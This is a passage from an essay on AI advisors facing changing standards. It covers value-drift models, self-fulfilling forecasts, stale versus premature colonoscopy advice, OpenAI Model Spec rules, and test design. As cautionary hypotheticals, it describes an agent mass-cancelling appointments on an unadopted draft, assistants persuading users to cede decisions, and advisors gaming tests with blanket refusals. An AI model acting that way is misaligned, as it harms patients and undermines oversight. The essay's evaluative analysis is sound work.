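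The delay is more serious if the environment depends on what people think, as professional norms do. In another extension, institutions move partly towards the population's average values. With the institutions' response rate and w both at 0.1, and L at 0.1 as before, society moves at half the speed it otherwise would, even with no pull from assistants. Raising that pull, a, to 0.2 reduces the speed to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Users slow the institutions down, which leaves users with less change to adapt to.

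The researchers propose an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its picture faster whenever the user falls behind. This requires knowing where E is. The assistant could perhaps find that out for a fashion in office clothing, but in 1961 people disagreed about what the right position on cancer diagnoses was. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would need indirect signals.

They also acknowledge that the model assumes people should follow every movement of E. If society began to abandon human rights, resistance would count as falling behind, even though an assistant that held its users to their earlier values might protect them. Other simplifications matter less for this question but still limit the results. All assistants behave alike, and the population never changes, although norms often shift as one generation replaces another. The rates are illustrative, and nobody knows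 whether the real value of a is closer to 0.2 or 0.002.

There is some evidence that it isn't zero. Tomašev and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. But in both experiments the AI drew people away from their earlier opinions, while the basic model assumes a pull towards the user's past. The results therefore fit better with an assistant that has a position of its own.

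### Forecasts of values that fulfil themselves

An assistant could have its own position because its developer chose one. The paper includes this case, with a fixed set of developer values that pulls every user towards the same point. For example, two groups might have circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, while the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's pull is as strong as each group's own learning, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never talk to each other.

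The same arithmetic applies if the fixed point is a forecast. Suppose nothing in society is changing and the best position stays at 0, but an assistant predicts that people will move to 1 and advises them accordingly. If its pull is 0.2 and w is 0.1, its users settle at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67. The developer then surveys them, finds they have moved two thirds of the way to the prediction, and concludes that the forecast was good. A false medical forecast can also change practice, but patients' outcomes may later show that it was wrong, whereas the changed opinions may be the only outcome anyone measures for an ethical forecast.

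PG-Coevolve comes closest to testing this, since the assistant influences the human stand-in. But in the published pseudocode, the assistant learns each century from the original historical model, not from the stand-in it has influenced, so the test can't show a forecast confirming itself. A developer could check for this by comparing users with similar people who don't use the assistant, though that would get harder as the number of non-users shrank.

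Fixing present values in place seems the more likely of the two dangers today. Models learn from past text and tend to agree with their users, so it can happen without anybody intending it. A self-fulfilling forecast requires someone to build the forecast in, but it could do more harm, because it would lead people to adopt values they had no reason to adopt and then look accurate. Both errors in the equations shrink as a does, so an assistant with less influence on its users' values does less damage whether its own values are out of date or its forecast is wrong.

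### Weighing past, present and future values

According to Tomašev and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person whose values change over time should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and expected future selves value. This takes her future values into account without simply adopting them. Tomašev and colleagues add that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives her future selves no weight.

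Suppose a patient is deciding whether to hear how long she is likely to live. Her past self would have slightly preferred not to know (−1), and her present self is frightened and strongly prefers not to (−3). Her future self will be glad of the chance to arrange care for her children (+4). If she weights her past, present and future selves at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is −0.5 and she shouldn't ask, but with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 it is +0.7 and she should. The method makes her consider her future self, whom she might otherwise forget, but the answer depends on weights she has to choose.

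One objection is that a future self's values may deserve no weight, even if we can predict them confidently, because they might result from exhaustion, propaganda or the advisor's own influence. If an assistant gradually persuaded patients to leave every decision to it, their future selves would approve, and counting that approval would give the assistant a reason to persuade them. One could count only the future values a person would reach through honest information and clear thinking, much as the reflection principle supports adopting a foreseen belief only if one expects to reach it rationally. This restriction is sensible, but applying it requires a moral judgment about which influences are honest, which cannot be derived from any set of weights.

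The proposal is also about one person's life, whereas many of the doctors who answered the 1977 questionnaire were different people from the doctors of 1961. A doctor in 1961 might owe something to her own future self, but it is harder to see why she should give weight to the preferences of strangers merely because they would practise later.

### Offering an argument and predicting agreement

"Most patients want to know, and you have no evidence that the truth harms them" is a moral argument with factual premises, and it would have been just as good if the profession had never changed. "Most doctors will tell their patients by 1977" is a prediction that came true, but a doctor who heard it could still ask why she should join the others.

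A prediction can be indirect evidence for an argument. If people who hear both sides and think carefully tend to end up with the same view, an advisor has some reason to take that view more seriously. The strength of this evidence depends on how they reached the view. Novack and colleagues found that 97% of the doctors they surveyed preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis, but that the doctors relied on personal conviction. Knowing that figure in advance would therefore have been weak evidence that telling patients was right.

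An argument also makes it easier for the listener to disagree. The doctor can check the surveys, point out that this patient has asked not to hear bad news, or reject the assumption that a patient's wishes should outweigh her family's. In the DeepMind model, a good argument works mainly by raising w, since it gives the user something to learn from. But a persuasive argument can be unsound and mislead the user, and Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. An advisor that makes a moral case to thousands of doctors should therefore include the best reasons against it.

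The doctor of 1961 would have done better to reason from patients' wishes than to rely on a perfect forecast of how the norm would change. Following the forecast, she would have disclosed the diagnosis. But *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean American and Mexican American participants were more likely to want the family to make medical decisions than African American and European American participants, most of whom favoured leaving them to the patient. The study recommended asking patients whether they wanted to receive the information themselves.

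Predicting a patient's wishes from her community's norms can also fail. Families in Saudi Arabia often ask doctors to keep a diagnosis from the patient, but Aljubran reports a small hospital survey in which 113 of 114 patients wanted to know everything about their cancer.

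## Wording the advice and testing the advisor

An advisor has to explain its recommendation to someone who can't see the guidelines, trials and forecasts behind it. When a standard is changing, a good answer names the one in force, with its issuing body and date, so that the reader or a pharmacist can look it up. It also describes the announced change, or the new evidence that supports a different approach, and makes clear that no body has adopted the new version yet. It recommends one course and gives the reason, because a reader who gets two versions and no recommendation has to make the forecast alone. Finally, it explains what would change the recommendation and who should confirm it, naming a particular clinic instead of "a doctor" if that clinic holds the test results.

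### One question answered three ways

The guideline in this example is invented. In 2018 a national bowel society recommended that people who had one or two small polyps removed have another colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) after three years. In 2024 it extended the interval to five years. In October 2026, after a large trial, it published a draft extending the interval to ten years, and it plans to decide in March 2027 whether to adopt it. A man who had two small polyps removed in December 2021 asks in December 2026 when his next colonoscopy is due.

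A stale answer follows the 2018 version:

> Guidelines recommend another colonoscopy three years after the removal of small polyps. Yours was due in December 2024, so you are two years overdue and should book one soon.

The man would do roughly the right thing, since he is also due now under the 2024 guideline, but he would worry about a delay that never happened. Someone whose polyps were removed in December 2023 would have the procedure two years early, with its small risk of bleeding or injury. Neither could easily spot the mistake, because the answer gives no issuing body or date.

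A premature answer follows the draft:

> Recent research shows that ten years is a safe interval after small polyps. You don't need another colonoscopy until December 2031.

The society might still settle on seven years, or keep the shorter interval for people with two polyps. By then the man may have cancelled his appointment, and he has no reason to check again in March because the answer doesn't mention that a decision is coming. Even if the society adopts ten years, the answer was poor because he couldn't tell from it that he was departing from the standard.

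A sound answer might read:

> Your next colonoscopy is due this month, five years after your last one, under the society's 2024 guideline. In October the society published a draft that would extend the interval to ten years, and it expects to decide in March 2027. Booking now is safer, because the draft may change and the right interval also depends on what the laboratory found in your polyps. If you would rather wait for the decision, the clinic that removed the polyps can advise you on whether a few months' delay is safe. Bleeding or a lasting change in your bowel habits is a reason not to wait.

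The recommendation to book is debatable. A short delay probably does little harm, and the man can't undo a colonoscopy he turns out not to need, so an advisor with the laboratory report might reasonably suggest waiting until March. This advisor hasn't seen the report, so it refers the question of waiting to the clinic.

### The same advice for a clinician and a software agent

A clinician needs more detail, including the exact recommendation and its grade, how long the trial followed its patients, and whether those patients resembled the clinician's own. The advisor can also estimate the probability that the society will adopt the draft and give the base rate it used. If doctor and patient decide to wait, the doctor should note in the record that the patient knew the current interval.

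A software agent has a harder problem, because it can't attach a caveat to an action as it can to an answer. Suppose a clinic lets an agent manage its colonoscopy bookings without asking anyone. An agent working from the 2018 version would book people two years early. One that anticipated the draft might cancel 600 appointments in a few minutes, and the clinic could fill those slots before anybody noticed. A sound agent keeps booking under the 2024 guideline, leaves existing appointments alone, and sends a named doctor a list of the patients the draft would affect. If the society adopts the draft in March, the agent should still ask before applying it, since the clinic may want to exclude some patients.

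OpenAI gives a similar example in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its GPT models should behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. It also told them to stay within an agreed scope even when going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. An agent authorized to apply the 2024 guideline therefore couldn't have applied the draft, however strong the trial was. Users couldn't override the rule on limiting side effects at that time, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that they can explicitly override it under the newest version.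 A clinic that lets an agent act alone should therefore write down its own rule about drafts.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The newest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and that the Spec is organised around five values. Two of these values are relevant to changing standards. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes following relevant professional norms. KIberblick adds that models should weigh the usefulness of context from earlier conversations and files against the risk that it is out of date. A saved note that a patient's clinic uses a three-year interval would be an example of such context.

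The October 2025 version set out detailed rules on uncertainty, though OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since. As a rule of thumb, it told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more explicit the greater the uncertainty and possible harm. OpenAI listed outdated information and predictions about the future among the causes of uncertainty. It told models to search when their knowledge might be out of date and, by default, to use phrases such as "if my information is up to date" rather than percentages.

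That last default suits casual conversation better than forecasts of how a standard will change. "The guideline may change" is true whether the chance is 5% or 80%, but a patient might reasonably wait at 80% and not at 5%. An advisor can be much more informative without false precision by saying, for example, "The society has published a draft and will decide in March."

Under the same version, models answering medical, legal and financial questions were supposed to provide information, leave definitive advice to a licensed professional and include a short disclaimer. In one example, a user asks why standing up quickly makes them dizzy. The acceptable answer gives the typical cause, a drop in blood pressure, along with other possibilities and when to see a doctor. "You have orthostatic hypotension" is unacceptable because it is a diagnosis. Developers could override this default, so a hospital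 could build an advisor that recommends treatment more directly.

This default favours the current standard, because an advisor can report a published recommendation as information, while a suggestion to depart from it is the advisor's own advice. Under the October 2025 rule, the sound answer to the colonoscopy question would probably have had to attribute "book now" to the guideline and leave the choice about waiting entirely to the clinic.

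OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. According to the *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A patient who writes that the interval "is now ten years", when the society has only published a draft, is relying on a false premise. If the advisor accepts that premise and uses it to calculate the next date, the advice will be premature.

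These provisions leave open whether "relevant professional norms" are those in force today or those that will apply when the consequences fall. The October 2025 version also ranked possible answers, from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom, with giving no answer in the middle. If the standard changes, an answer's rank depends on the date. "Five years" is the right answer in December 2026, but someone who grades it in April 2027, after the society has adopted ten years, might mark it wrong.

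The newest version does warn against acting on predictions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI objects to a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose". The model may help users reflect, but it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from the company itself. The passage is about what people want from a model, so it doesn't directly cover clinical guidelines. By analogy, though, an advisor may report that a panel will probably choose ten years but shouldn't act as if the panel already has. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. An example about a draft guideline would be more useful than most of them.

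OpenAI faced a similar choice about its own standard. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec told a model to follow the edition it was trained on and to ignore earlier, later or alternative ones. However, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually describes the behaviour it wants between zero and three months ahead of the present. One advantage of fixing the edition is that a user can't change a model's rules by pasting in a supposed newer version. The same policy would be bad for medicine, because an advisor that ignored every guideline published after its training would give outdated advice until its developer replaced it.

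### Which possible changes to leave out

One objection to the sound answer is that almost any recommendation could change. If an advisor mentioned every possible revision, patients would have to search for the advice among the warnings. An average strong recommendation has about a 5% chance of changing within 18 months, based on the estimate from American heart guidelines, so roughly 19 in 20 warnings about such recommendations would be false alarms over that period.

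People may also stop paying attention to warnings they see too often. OpenAI cautioned that too many approval requests from agents could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Reading a warning differs from approving an action, but a patient who has seen the same warning under every answer could easily skip it when it matters.

A workable rule is to mention a pending change only when it could alter what the person does. The man whose colonoscopy is due this month should hear about the draft, because he might prefer to wait for the decision. A woman who had polyps removed in November 2026 is due again in November 2031 under the current guideline and in 2036 under the draft. She has nothing to decide for five years, so the advisor can omit the draft and tell her to check the guideline again before she books.

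The limit also depends on what the person could lose. Even a 10% chance that a panel will soon withdraw its recommendation might be worth mentioning before an irreversible operation, but hardly before a minor precaution.

The advisor may also misjudge what the person could do. The woman may be about to move to a country where she would have to pay for the procedure, so a ten-year interval would affect her plans. Under the October 2025 Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding counts as a lie of omission. The advisor should therefore answer fully if she asks about future changes, and it can offer further detail rather than include it all in the first reply. OpenAI similarly recommended that long accounts of the side effects of an advisor's advice give the key points first and the rest on request.

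### A test that catches both errors

A developer can look for stale and premature advice in the same test by mixing three kinds of question:

- **Changed:** the profession has replaced its standard, so the old answer is stale.
- **False alarm:** a small trial suggested a change that never came, so the new answer is premature.
- **Quiet:** the standard has stayed the same and no new evidence has challenged it.

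Suppose the test has 100 changed questions and 100 unchanged ones, with the unchanged ones split evenly between false alarms and quiet questions. An advisor gives the old answer to 15 of the changed questions, a stale rate of 15%, and a new answer to 12 of the unchanged questions, a premature rate of 12%. If a premature error does twice as much harm as a stale one, the premature errors do 24 units of harm and the stale ones 15, so the developer should work on premature advice first, even though the stale rate is higher. The two totals would be equal if a premature error did 1.25 times as much harm as a stale one.

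The table compares this advisor with two that use no judgment. It counts a stale error as 1 and a premature error as 2.

| Advisor | Errors on 100 changed questions | Errors on 50 false alarms | Errors on 50 quiet questions | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always repeats the newest claim | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Always repeats the old standard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The advisor in the example | 15 | 11 | 1 | 39 |

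Some existing benchmarks contain only questions whose standards have changed. The first advisor would get a perfect score on such a test, because the newest claim is always right when every standard has changed. The advisor in the example would score 85% and look worse. Training a model to do well on such a test would teach it to believe every new trial.

The October 2025 Model Spec gives a small example of how a recent date can mislead. In the example, a model asked for Paraguay's population should search and report Worldometer's January 2025 estimate of 6,972,807. OpenAI classed 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a violation because the knowledge was "likely out of date". But the newer figure is 14% higher, and the population can hardly have grown that much in under three years. Most of the gap must come from how the two sources arrived at their numbers, so the advisor needs to know which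 method is better and can't judge that by date.

Developers should report false alarms and quiet questions separately, because real users ask them in different proportions from the test. In the example, the premature rate is 22% on false alarms and 2% on quiet questions. Suppose that of 1,000 real questions, 100 concern changed standards, 50 are false alarms and 850 are quiet. The advisor would then give 15 stale answers and 28 premature ones. Quiet questions would account for 17 of the premature answers, even though the error rate on them is only 2%.

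The sample should also be larger than in this example. With 100 questions of each type, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 23% for the stale rate and 7% to 20% for the premature rate, so the developer couldn't be confident that the same type of error would do more harm in another test. The developer also shouldn't use the same ratio of harms for every question. Missing a new emergency treatment can be far worse than adopting a harmless precaution too soon, so clinicians should rate the harm of each error for each question before anyone sees the model's answers.

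Questions about false alarms are the hardest to find, because a change that hasn't come yet may still come. Testers can look for a trial that attracted attention but was followed by a revision that kept the recommendation. Older cases are easier to confirm, but a model may have learned how they ended, so the test also needs recent cases whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Testers can catch both premature and stale advice by asking some questions twice, with a different date each time. For example, a German tenant who wanted to object to the end of a lease needed to send a signed letter in December 2024, but an email was enough in January 2025.

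The answer key has to follow the version of the standard in force on the date in the question. OpenAI encountered a mild mismatch between versions in its own evaluations of whether models follow the Model Spec. It acknowledges that a small part of the apparent improvement from older to newer models comes from measuring the older ones against more recent policies.

The grader also needs to be independent of the advisor. In its main analysis, *SpecEval* (2025) uses the same model to answer questions and to judge whether the answers comply with its developer's specification. That can reveal whether a model is consistent, but it would be a poor way to detect premature advice. A model that answers as if the society had already adopted the ten-year interval would mark that error as correct.

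For each answer, graders should record the advisor's recommendation separately from any possible changes it mentioned. An answer to a false-alarm question may mention the trial without being premature if it keeps the current recommendation and explains that no standard-setting body has adopted the change. Graders also need to count refusals and needless warnings. Otherwise an advisor could avoid all stale and premature errors by always replying "ask your doctor", or add a warning to every answer without lowering its score.

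An agent may give a sound explanation but take the wrong action, so testers should grade what it did in a copy of the booking system. Under the newest Model Spec, GPT models are to treat the side effects of their actions as real even in an apparent simulation, so suspecting a test doesn't excuse an agent for cancelling appointments.

Finally, developers should find out what readers do with the advice. They could show one group the sound colonoscopy answer, a second group the same answer without the mention of the draft, and a third the premature answer, then ask everyone whether they would book and which guideline is in force. If readers of the sound answer decide against booking about as often as readers of the premature one, they are taking the mention of the draft as a recommendation, and the developer needs to reword it.
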